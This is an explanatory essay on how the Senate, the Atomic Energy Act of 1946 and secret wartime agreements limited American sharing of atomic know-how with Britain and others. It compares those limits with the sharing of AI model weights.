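# How Domestic Law and Politics Limit a Technological Leader's Ability to Share

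## What a leader can share, and who at home can stop it

A technological leader is a state or company that is ahead in a technology, even if others have it too. A leader may share because an ally helped build the technology, because a rival may accept limits on its own programme in return for some of the benefits, or because the leader thinks the technology too dangerous for one country to hold. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five international security arrangements and found that two offer benefits to encourage countries to join. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members with nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons helps its own with peaceful chemistry.

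A technological leader that wants to share must negotiate at home as well as with foreign governments. A president may need votes in the legislature, and a company's directors answer to its shareholders. The United States faced most of these obstacles with the atomic bomb. It promised Britain a continuing partnership during the Second World War, ended that partnership by statute in 1946, and did not restore it in a lasting form until 1958. Some of the same obstacles now make it harder to share artificial intelligence.

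### Five things to share

"Sharing" can mean at least five different acts.

| What the leader gives | The atomic bomb | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | The physics of fission | Research on how models learn |
| Industrial know-how | How to build and run a plutonium plant | How to carry out a very large training run |
| Materials or equipment | Uranium ore | Advanced chips |
| The finished capability | A bomb, or a complete design for one | Model weights: the numbers that make up a trained model, with which the holder can run it |
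| Joint control | A partner's veto over use, or an international owner | A partner's veto over release, or an international laboratory |

Governments that use one word for all five end up quarrelling over what it covers. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, took this to include the information Britain needed for its own atomic programme. Truman answered that the words covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him they meant plant designs. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, also records Attlee's complaint that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, where they gained, but much less where they would have to give. Attlee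 had a point, since from July 1946 the two countries split new uranium ore equally while the information stayed in America. But the ore arrangement also hurt the Americans, because stocks piled up in Britain far beyond current needs while the American programme ran short.

Basic science was the easiest of the five to share, because so much of it was already public. Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, advised Truman in a memorandum now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* that the theory was widely known and that keeping it secret was futile. Other countries lacked the engineering. Having the know-how was also different from having the finished weapon. Winston Churchill, returning to office in 1951, thought that Britain "should have the art rather than the article", according to Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.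 His scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, soon talked him out of this view.

Under joint control, unlike the other forms of sharing, the leader hands over no object and perhaps no information, only some of its freedom to act. An ambitious version dates from 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a study for the State Department, started from an American commitment to seek international arrangements against the destructive use of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch then took a modified plan to the United Nations, under which an international agency would control uranium mining and the separation of bomb material, and the United States would scrap its arsenal once the agency was working. A more modest version is a promise not to use the weapon without a partner's agreement. Roosevelt made Churchill that promise, and it angered senators more than any transfer of information did.

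### Four limits at home

The limits differ mainly in who can lift them, and how fast.

A prohibition is a law that forbids sharing outright. According to a State Department record, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the United States from exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective safeguards against destructive use existed. Congress had to do so by joint resolution, which both houses pass and send to the president. The president therefore could not lift the ban without both chambers, and Britain waited twelve years for a lasting agreement.

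Where the law requires consent, the leader may share once another body agrees. An American treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, so a third of the senators plus one can block it indefinitely, though a willing Senate can approve it in an afternoon. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, reports that in September 1947 John L. Sullivan, then Under Secretary of the Navy for Air, told colleagues he did not see how the Senate could possibly ratify a treaty on international atomic control.

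Officials can sometimes avoid a consent requirement by choosing a different form of agreement. In January 1948 the Truman administration replaced its wartime agreements with Britain with a "modus vivendi", an informal and interim arrangement. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the committee of both houses that oversaw atomic matters, that his lawyers had advised that such an arrangement did not need Senate confirmation. "This device seems to suit our book," he added. It also suited the committee, because the administration had consulted its members before reopening the talks, and their informal approval took the place of a vote.

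Even when the law allows an act, someone may be able to punish the leader for it politically. Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican senator on foreign policy, disliked the wartime promises to Britain. In November 1947, Forrestal noted in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* that Vandenberg would feel bound to propose conditions on long-term aid to England if the administration did not achieve its aims in the coming talks, which included scrapping those promises. No statute gave one senator a veto over them. Vandenberg could drop the threat once he was satisfied, and less than two months later the three governments had ended the terms he objected to.

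The fourth kind of limit applies to companies. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and its shareholders. If the board of an AI company decided to give its model weights to an international body for free, a shareholder could sue, arguing that the directors had given away the firm's main asset, even if no secrecy law forbade the transfer. Shareholders could remove this obstacle by approving a change to the company's charter, or a judge could remove it by ruling for the directors. The president has no direct role in either decision. A shareholder vote might take weeks or months, and a lawsuit might take years.

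Private interests can also restrain a state that has no such duty. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention out of concern for proprietary information.

### The atomic partnership in August 1945

A British committee concluded in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Brown credits Britain with being the first state to decide to acquire one. When Roosevelt proposed a joint project that autumn, the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. Within about a year, the American effort had become the Manhattan Project, and Britain could not spare the steel or skilled men for even a pilot plant. By then the Americans were reluctant to collaborate.

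Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, describes how that reluctance worked. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, held that information should go only to people who needed it and could use it for the war. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's close adviser, told the British ambassador that officials who expected to return to big business were eager to keep control of the commercial uses of atomic energy.

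Roosevelt and Churchill settled the matter, for the duration of the war, at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) is barely two pages long. Its terms on information came in three grades:

- Members of a new Combined Policy Committee (three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian) and their immediate technical advisers would exchange everything.
- Scientists working on the same part of the field in the two countries would have full exchange in research and development.
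- On the design, construction and operation of large plants, exchange would depend on ad hoc arrangements that the committee approved, and the test was whether they would help to finish the project sooner.

So the promise was weakest for the most valuable knowledge. Britain also gave up nearly all its claims to post-war commercial benefits. The president would set the terms, and Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world".

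The two men also agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without each other's consent. The United States had to get British consent before bombing Japan, as a State Department editorial note confirms, though by Kimball's account Churchill gave it rather casually, initialling a minute that told British officials to go along with whatever the Americans decided.

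The Quebec text did not plainly promise that the exchange of information would outlast the war. Arneson read the agreement as having one aim, to complete the weapon as early as possible. The post-war promise came a year later, in an aide-mémoire of a conversation at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park in September 1944. The two leaders rejected telling the world about the project as a step toward international control. They also agreed that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". This promise went much further than the Quebec agreement, and hardly anyone in Washington knew about it.

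Brown writes that Roosevelt never disclosed the aide-mémoire to any member of his government. That may be slightly too strong, because a note on the British copy mentions another copy that went to Admiral Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, to hand to Cherwell. But after Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of what he had promised. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one. According to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill sent a photograph by a trusted officer.

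Congress did not know about either document. Roosevelt had made both commitments on his own signature, without a vote in either house, and the Joint Committee heard about the arrangements only in May 1947. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the members learned on 5 May that half the ore from the Belgian Congo was going to Britain, and on 12 May Acheson told them about the British veto over the bomb. Vandenberg and his colleague Bourke Hickenlooper were "shocked and outraged", and in August Hickenlooper wrote to the Secretary of State that the agreement was "intolerable".

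Part of the secret came out on 30 October 1945, when Raymond Blackburn, a British MP, gave the House of Commons some details of the Quebec Agreement. Reporters questioned Truman the next day, and he replied that, as nearly as he could find out, the three countries were in "equal partnership" on developing atomic energy. Hansard (1951) records the exchange, along with a British minister's statement that both governments still opposed publication. An attentive senator could therefore have known in 1945 that a deal existed, but not what was in it. The treaty record, UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943), lists the command paper containing the text under 1954.

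Secrecy let Roosevelt share without asking anyone. It also meant that when Congress voted in 1946 to end the exchange, its members had not seen the promises they were overriding.

### AI in December 2026, and where the comparison fails

Private American companies lead in AI. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. The American government does not own the leading models, and it controls sharing abroad mainly through its power to require an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item, software or technology to a foreign country or person.

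*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. The comparison has drawn many objections, and three differences between the technologies matter most for sharing.

Private ownership limits what a president can share. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, so Roosevelt could promise its results to Churchill. A president today can promise another government a licence to buy chips, but cannot simply hand over the weights of a company's model. The company may be able to share them without a vote in Congress. Domestic limits therefore apply separately to the government and the company, and permission for one does not settle what the other may do.

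The United States also has no monopoly on AI models. It was the only country with the bomb until the Soviet test of 1949, and when it cut Britain off, Britain had to build its own plants. A country that cannot get American models in 2026 can download a Chinese one, so an American refusal does less harm and an American offer is less valuable. The competition might also make legislators more protective, since one careless transfer could erase a lead of a few months. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

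A leader that shares model weights cannot take them back, because weights are a file that the recipient can copy at almost no cost. The ore that went to Britain was recoverable, at least in part. Lovett told the committee that under the 1948 arrangement the United States would receive all of the Congo's production for two years, and Britain's stockpile of about 3,200 tons would shrink. Hatz cites work on computing power that finds no direct nuclear parallel to the risk from releasing trained weights. A company that lets foreigners use a model on its own servers can still cut them off, so this kind of access is closer to the ore than to the bomb design.

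Hatz thinks the analogy is still useful despite such differences, because there is a lesson even in a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. The analogy is probably a little stronger for domestic limits, since much of the comparison is about American government rather than technology, and the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties hasn't changed since 1945. Still, the atomic bomb is a single case, a weakness Hatz also notes, and it offers almost no guidance on directors' duties.

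## Consent of the legislature: the Senate and American atomic offers, 1945–1946

A treaty to put atomic energy under international control would have needed the Senate's consent. The Senate never voted on one, because negotiations with the Soviet Union failed first. Senators still had some influence on what the United States offered, through anticipatory consent, in which a legislature limits an offer before any vote because negotiators know they will eventually need its support. Legislators let the negotiators know what they would refuse, and the negotiators drop that part, delay it or attach conditions to it.

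It is hard to prove that a legislature kept a negotiator from making an offer. When a legislature rejects a treaty, there is a roll call, but an offer that nobody made leaves little evidence, and perhaps the negotiator never wanted to make it. The best evidence would be a draft that changed after senators complained, in a way the negotiator had not already chosen.

### The declaration of 15 November 1945

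On 15 November 1945, Truman read reporters a statement he had signed with Attlee and Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister (Truman, 1945, *The President's News Conference Following the Signing of a Joint Declaration*). The three leaders offered to exchange scientists and basic scientific information with any nation that would do the same. They held back the details of industrial use of atomic energy because a country could use largely the same methods to make bombs. They would share those details "just as soon as effective enforceable safeguards" against military use could be devised.

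They left the rest to a United Nations commission, which was to make proposals on four subjects:

- the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends
- control of atomic energy, to ensure that countries used it only peacefully
- the elimination of atomic weapons from national armaments
- inspection and other safeguards against violations

The commission would work in separate stages, and success in each would build the confidence needed for the next. The leaders suggested that it start with the exchange of scientists and information and then turn to raw materials.

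The three governments had made the sharing of industrial know-how conditional on safeguards nearly a month before the senators protested to Byrnes. But inspection came last on the list, and they attached no safeguards to the scientific exchange.

The offer to exchange scientific information gave away fairly little, because the American government had already published the basic science of the bomb in the Smyth report in August 1945. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for a House subcommittee, notes that the report stayed within the limits of security. Exchanging scientists was riskier, since a physicist who had worked on the bomb could take a good deal of know-how abroad.

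Congressional leaders gathered around Truman's desk while he read. He took no questions, and the three men had already signed, so it was too late to change the wording.

By then the Senate had created its own Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), which opened hearings in late November. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, was also working on a domestic atomic energy bill. The committee's members included Vandenberg and Tom Connally, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. On 1 October Connally had told a veterans' organisation in Chicago that he strongly opposed revealing the secret of the bomb.

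### The senators' protests before Moscow

Secretary of State James Byrnes wanted to take the November plan to the Soviet Union quickly. In late November he sent Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, an agenda for a meeting of the three foreign ministers in Moscow. The atomic commission was the first item (State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*, 1945). Byrnes added that Britain and America need not agree on every detail before talking to the Soviets.

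On 10 December, shortly before he left for Moscow, Byrnes described his plan to a group of senators. They objected strongly. Vandenberg wrote in his diary that Byrnes meant to exchange scientists and scientific information as a separate first step, and he called this appeasement because Russia had nothing to exchange. On 14 December, after Byrnes had left, Vandenberg, Connally and other senators took their complaint to the White House. Truman told them he did not intend to disclose anything about the bomb until there were arrangements for inspection and safeguards. Acheson, running the State Department in Byrnes's absence, cabled the senators' worries to Moscow, and Byrnes replied that he would stay within the November declaration.

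Both men were describing the same plan, although the diary and the diplomatic reply seem to conflict. Byrnes was keeping to the declaration, which did allow a first step without safeguards. Truman's answer did not resolve that problem. He had promised to protect information about the bomb, while Byrnes was proposing to exchange basic science, and nobody had defined the exact boundary between the two.

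### What changed in the Moscow text

Byrnes circulated the American paper on 18 December, at the end of a session of more than three hours spent mostly on peace treaties. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked only whether the Americans had already published it. According to a footnote in the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Third Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945), this version lacked the paper's final paragraph, which the Americans added on 20 December.

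The addition was the clause about working in stages. Byrnes asked the other ministers on 23 December to include it in the agreement and explained that it came from the November declaration, according to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945).

The senators were probably not responsible for the clause, although Byrnes added it within a week of their visit to Truman. At most, they got him to restore a sentence from November. The version that Byrnes circulated four days after the visit did not contain the clause. The British also wanted it. Addison (1945), in *Addison to Commonwealth Government*, a cable of 20 December from the British Dominions Secretary to Australia, says that London would have preferred to have procedure by stages in the commission's terms. The clause also did little to meet the senators' complaint,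 since a separate first stage of scientific exchange was what worried Vandenberg.

Byrnes made one real concession to the Soviets in Moscow. The Americans had wanted the commission to answer to the General Assembly, where most members leaned towards the United States. Molotov wanted it under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Byrnes agreed that the commission would report to the Council and be accountable to it in security matters. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls this "no mere procedural difference".

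When the ministers published their agreement on 27 December, however, Vandenberg's main objection on atomic energy was to the order of the four subjects. If the commission worked through them in stages, with inspection last, the United States might have to give things away before it could check on other countries. This was a natural way to read the text. TIME's *Safety in a Package* described the four subjects as four stages, and reported that Byrnes had "stuck to the terms" of the November declaration but still ran into a "senatorial hornets' nest".

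Vandenberg met with Truman and Acheson and received an official interpretation. Papers Past's *Second Thoughts*, a newspaper dispatch from Washington dated 30 December, reports his account. The State Department had advised him that the order of the list did not matter, that the four subjects "should be read together", and that full security requirements would accompany each. Congress would ultimately have to approve every phase. Truman cleared Vandenberg's statement before its release. The *New York Times* correspondent took it as a definite, though informal, assurance that no atomic secret would go to any country until inspection and control were working.

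This is the clearest case of the Senate narrowing the offer. The Moscow text stayed the same, but the administration had tied itself to a stricter reading of it. In November, Truman could have begun a scientific exchange with the Soviet Union without waiting for inspectors or for Congress. After 30 December, doing so would have meant breaking a public assurance. No court could have enforced that assurance, but Vandenberg could press the administration to keep it. He and Connally were both delegates to the first General Assembly in January, which had to approve the commission, and any later treaty would need their votes.

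### The Acheson–Lilienthal report and Baruch

The United States now needed a plan to put before the commission, and Byrnes assigned the work to a committee under Acheson. Wu dates Acheson's appointment to December, but the committee's letter, Acheson (1946), in *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, gives 7 January 1946, which was after the assurance to Vandenberg. The committee was to study the controls and safeguards needed to protect the American government. Its other members were Bush, Conant, the lawyer John McCloy and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, did most of the detailed work, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading technical member. Neither the committee nor the board included a member of Congress.

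Their design was bolder than anything the senators had asked for. An international authority would own or run the dangerous parts of the industry. Inspection would matter less because no country could legitimately run such plants itself. This idea probably would not have survived if fear of the Senate had controlled the plan's substance.

The concern for consent is easier to see in the plan's timing. Wu describes the Acheson committee as insisting on a step-by-step approach. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* puts some steps in the order the scheme needed to work, but leaves much of the schedule to depend on what the various nations would accept. In the covering letter, Acheson's committee added that the plan did not settle when the United States should stop making bombs, and that the government would have to decide this through its constitutional processes. Byrnes then published the report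 as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, with a foreword that called it a basis for discussion and "not a statement of policy".

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the American plan. The usual explanation is that Byrnes wanted someone whom conservative senators trusted. Lilienthal was dismayed, and wrote in his diary that the job needed a younger and less vain man, whom the Russians would not suspect of trying to put them in a hole. If the usual explanation is right, the administration picked its negotiator partly to reassure senators, and lost some credibility abroad as a result.

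Baruch did not want to be a mere spokesman for a report that was already public, and he bargained with the administration for months. He eventually accepted most of the report but insisted on one major change, "immediate and certain" penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The report had deliberately left out penalties so as not to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union. The Department of Energy's history attributes the change to Baruch himself. Senators would probably have found a plan with penalties easier to defend, but that doesn't show that he added them for the Senate's sake.

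In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch said that the United States would provide enough information for other countries to understand its proposals, and that further disclosures would depend on ratification of the treaty. For the United States, this meant that the Senate would have to consent before the important information left the country.

### Would Truman and Byrnes have offered more?

The main rival explanation is that the senators were pressing for restrictions Truman already favoured. He had restricted atomic information from the start. According to a State Department record, his orders of August 1945 allowed officials to name people and organisations in the project, but barred them from disclosing anything that would be useful to a foreign government and hard for it to get without spying.

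The most generous early proposal also disappeared well before the December protests. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, sent on 11 September, urged a direct approach to Russia. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* summarised and supported its terms. The United States might stop making bombs if Britain and Russia promised to do the same, and might impound its existing bombs if all three agreed that none would use the bomb without the others' consent. Even Stimson did not propose to reveal how to build a bomb.

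| Date | Proposal or assurance | What the United States would give | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 1945 | Stimson's memorandum | A halt to bomb-making and the impounding of existing bombs | Matching promises from Britain and Russia |
| 15 November 1945 | Three-power declaration | Basic science at once, industrial know-how later | Reciprocity for the science, enforceable safeguards for the know-how |
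| 27 December 1945 | Moscow agreement | Support for a UN commission on the same four subjects | Work in stages |
| 30 December 1945 | Assurance to Vandenberg | Nothing about the bomb outside a complete plan | Security at each stage, and approval by Congress |
| 14 June 1946 | Baruch's plan | International control of the industry, and eventually the end of the American arsenal | A ratified treaty, working controls and penalties without a veto |

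The biggest retreat, from Stimson's memorandum to the November declaration, took place inside the executive. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) show Byrnes leading it. On 10 October he said that he had begged Stimson not to recommend international consultation and was in "closest agreement" with Groves. He wanted to see first whether the Allies could work out a decent peace. On 23 October, according to further State Department minutes, he doubted that anyone could inspect freely in the Soviet Union when American representatives had trouble even getting around Romania and Bulgaria.

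Neither argument was about Congress. The domestic pressure that came up on 10 October was in favor of international control. Forrestal, then Secretary of the Navy, warned that demands for it were growing at home, and Byrnes agreed. Still, officials may have had the Senate in mind without mentioning it. The Attorney General, who opposed sharing information with Russia, suggested that Truman ask Congress to take up the issue, according to *Pages 56-57 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023).

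Groves was less rigid than Byrnes's remark suggests. In November he and Bush tentatively proposed, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development* (Bush and Groves, 1945), that the United States keep producing bomb material but store it as bars instead of assembling it into weapons. International inspectors would be invited to verify this once an inspection system was working. The plan would have given other countries some reassurance without giving them any know-how. The three leaders left it out of their declaration, and there is no sign that a senator influenced the omission.

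The rival explanation fits the autumn well but December less well. By late November Byrnes, who had earlier pleaded against consultation, had made the atomic commission the first item on his Moscow agenda and was willing to begin with a scientific exchange. The senators prevented this small first step and made Congress's approval a condition of anything further. They did not cause the much larger refusal to share industrial know-how without safeguards, on which Truman, Byrnes and even Stimson's supporters largely agreed.

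A wider offer probably would not have led to a deal. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, rejected Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", and called for a ban on atomic weapons before verification. In October 1946 another Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb as fast as it could. An exchange of scientists in early 1946 would have been a low-risk way to find out whether Moscow was open to anything less ambitious, but Truman could hardly have tried it after the assurance to Vandenberg.

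## Prohibition by statute: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Truman's assurance to Vandenberg was only a political promise, which a future president could have dropped. Seven months later, Congress put a similar restriction into law in the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

The Act mainly settled who would run the atomic programme at home. It moved the programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. But Congress also banned most of the sharing that Britain hoped for, and made no exception for countries that had helped to build the bomb. The Act only partly deserves its reputation for breaking the Anglo-American partnership, because Truman had already refused to give Britain plant designs in April, more than three months before he signed it.

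### What Congress made secret

Section 10 of U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) set up a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on three subjects:

- the manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of fissionable material to produce power

Information on these subjects was secret from the moment it existed, no matter who discovered it. No official had to decide first that it was sensitive, as normally happens when a document is classified. A physicist who thought of a better way to make plutonium while working alone and without government money would have been creating Restricted Data. Lawyers later called such information "born secret".

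Information stopped being "restricted data" only when the Commission determined that publishing it would not harm the country's defence and security. The Commission could therefore release a fact to everyone, including the Soviet Union, but the definition had no category for facts that could be shared with Britain and withheld from the Soviet Union.

Congress set the penalties according to what the offender intended or had reason to believe.

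| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone would use it to injure the United States or give an advantage to any foreign nation | 10 years in prison and a $10,000 fine |
| Disclosing or acquiring it with intent to give an advantage to any foreign nation | 20 years and $20,000 |
| Disclosing or acquiring it with intent to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it |

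"Any foreign nation" included Britain. An American engineer who explained a plutonium plant to a former British colleague in order to help the British programme risked twenty years in prison, even if the engineer believed that a stronger Britain was good for America. A colleague who had asked for the explanation risked the same sentence. The one safeguard was that no prosecution could begin without the express direction of the Attorney General. A president could therefore protect an official in practice, but the official could not count on the next Attorney General to take the same view.

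A separate clause barred the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards "have been established". This was stricter than the three-power declaration of November 1945, under which a convincing plan on paper might have been enough. Congress required working safeguards and made itself the judge of whether they worked, whereas the three leaders had left open who would decide.

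The clause on exchange mentioned only industrial uses, not weapons. Weapons information was Restricted Data, however, so the criminal penalties still applied to it. In 1946 Britain wanted help with plutonium plants, which fell under both the exchange clause and the Restricted Data penalties.

### Who could lift each ban

Congress treated the things a leader might share very differently.

| What the United States might share | Rule in the Act | Who could allow it |
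|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Free exchange encouraged, outside Restricted Data | The Commission |
| Industrial know-how | No exchange until safeguards exist | Both houses by joint resolution, with the president's signature or over a veto |
| Uranium ore | Export by licence | The Commission, unless it thought the export would harm defence and security |
| Fissionable material | No export, and no distribution to foreign governments | Congress, by changing the law or approving an agreement |
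| Finished weapons | No authority to export | Congress, in the same ways |
| Joint control | An approved international arrangement overrides the Act | Two thirds of the Senate for a treaty, or both houses for another agreement |

Starting sixty days after the Act took effect, no "person" could export fissionable material or take part, directly or indirectly, in producing it abroad. An American engineering firm therefore could not build a production plant in Britain, even if it sent only staff. The term "person" included other government agencies but not the Commission, so a separate clause forbade the Commission to distribute fissionable material to any foreign government. Ore was much easier to export because the Commission could issue a licence for it.

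The president could keep the ban in place by vetoing a joint resolution on safeguards. His other powers under the Act were mostly domestic. He chose the commissioners but could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Bomb production also required his approval at least once a year.

The Act also allowed sharing without a finding about safeguards. Under section 8, an "international arrangement" would override any part of the Act that conflicted with it. Congress defined this as a treaty approved by the Senate, or an agreement approved by Congress after the Act passed. Truman could therefore have signed a new atomic agreement with Britain and asked both houses to approve it by ordinary majorities, without waiting for United Nations controls. He could also have bypassed the House by sending the Senate a treaty.

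The president could no longer make a binding promise with his signature alone, as Roosevelt had. The wartime promises at Quebec and Hyde Park did not qualify under section 8, because nobody had ever submitted them to Congress and its override applied only to arrangements made after the Act.

The new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each group. Every bill on atomic energy went to this committee, so in practice a president who wanted to share atomic information after 1946 had to persuade its members first. The Commission also had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so its members would have been the first to notice if he tried to share information quietly.

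### How an open bill became a secrecy law

Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted the first bill, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945. Bush, Conant and Groves testified for it. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, including Leo Szilard and Harold Urey, attacked it because they feared that military officers would dominate the new agency and disliked the secrecy rules, which carried penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Vandenberg held the bill up in the Senate.

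McMahon introduced his alternative, S. 1717, on 20 December. It provided for full-time civilian commissioners and was liberal about research, and most of the scientists supported it. Truman sent McMahon his views on the bill on 1 February 1946 and, according to *Pages 37-38 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. Confidential File* (2023), praised the committee's hearings as thorough and impartial. At that point the scientists seemed to have won.

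On 16 February the news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected and exposed a spy ring. Canada had arrested about twenty people. McMahon called a closed session of his committee to hear Groves, Byrnes and FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. This was awkward as well as alarming for Britain, because the leak had come from one of its own scientists just as it was asking for more information.

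The more conservative members then rewrote the bill, changing the title of section 10 from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and adding the category of Restricted Data. The rewritten bill allowed the death penalty, even though the scientists had opposed an earlier bill over its ten-year sentence.

The armed forces also recovered some of their influence. An amendment by Vandenberg created a Military Liaison Committee, with members from the War and Navy Departments. The Commission had to consult it on military matters, including the control of weapons information. If the committee objected to a Commission action, the Secretary of War or of the Navy could take the dispute to the president. This gave officers a formal way to try to stop the release of information to another country.

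The secrecy was older than the spy case, although the case is the usual explanation for the change and the timing fits well. The history *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes Congress as continuing the Manhattan Project's rigid controls. Physicists had started these controls before the Army was involved. Szilard pressed his colleagues from early 1939 to withhold papers on fission, and by June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing such papers before publication.

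One of the papers they withheld reported that carbon would work well to slow neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. This gave people who knew the story a good reason to believe in secrecy, even if they had never heard of Gouzenko. Peacetime controls also probably seemed less strange to scientists who had already spent years working under wartime ones.

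The Canadian case probably explains why section 10 was so severe better than it explains why the section was enacted. It explains the ban on industrial exchange least well, because Truman had made such exchange conditional on safeguards three months before the arrests became public.

The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June 1946. The bill met more resistance in the House, which passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. Some opponents there thought it was still too open and would give away the secret of the bomb. Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored it in the House, answered that America's lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that free research could preserve its lead in science. The two houses agreed on a final text on 26 July. Any House member who wanted to argue for sharing plant designs with Britain would have had to do so in a debate about whether the bill protected secrets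 well enough.

### The quarrel over "full and effective cooperation"

While Congress was rewriting the bill, the three governments could not agree on what they had promised one another in November 1945. The memorandum that Truman, Attlee and King signed on 16 November, the day after their public declaration, had only three points. As Arneson quotes it, the signatories wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". They agreed to keep the Combined Policy Committee and the joint body that bought uranium, and they asked the committee to recommend suitable arrangements.

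The text was vague partly because it was written in a hurry. The U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, from December 1945, records Robert Patterson, by then Secretary of War, explaining that there had not been time during Attlee's visit to write a formal replacement for the Quebec Agreement. Groves and Sir John Anderson, who had come with Attlee, had instead drawn up a longer paper of headings for one. The two countries already disagreed about how much they had settled, since Patterson called the paper a basis for discussion, while Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, understood it as guidance on how to carry out the leaders' instructions.

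At the same meeting, the committee, chaired by Byrnes, set up a sub-committee to draft the new agreement, with Groves as its American member. The committee chose to make it an executive agreement, which would not need a Senate vote. In the month that McMahon introduced his bill, American officials were therefore still planning to renew the partnership without asking Congress.

The resulting draft provided for full and effective exchange of the information each country needed for its own programme. When it reached the committee, apparently at a meeting on 15 February 1946, the American members objected, citing Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which requires member states to register their international agreements with the UN for publication. They argued that a new atomic agreement could not stay secret and that publishing it might spoil the talks on international control.

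Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. American officials also doubted that they should help put such plants in a country that would be so exposed in another war.

In April the British tried to get around Article 102 by proposing that the committee simply record the terms of cooperation in its minutes, as a temporary measure until the UN talks ended. The Americans, with Canadian support, replied that this would still change the basis of the Quebec Agreement, so they would have to report it. The committee reached deadlock on 15 April.

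The Article 102 argument was reasonable, but it can't have been the whole explanation. Attlee later complained that the Americans would not even let cooperation continue by administrative action, which would have required no new agreement to register. When the governments replaced the Quebec Agreement in January 1948, they recorded the new terms in an agreed minute of the Combined Policy Committee, almost exactly the form that the Americans had rejected in 1946. By then the UN talks had little chance of succeeding, which suggests that the concern in 1946 was publicity and timing more than the Charter.

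Attlee took the matter to Truman on 16 April. Truman summarises the exchange in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs that newspapers printed in 1956. Attlee argued that full and effective cooperation had to mean at least a full interchange of information and a fair division of materials. The two countries had agreed to build the large plants in America, so the engineering knowledge had accumulated there.

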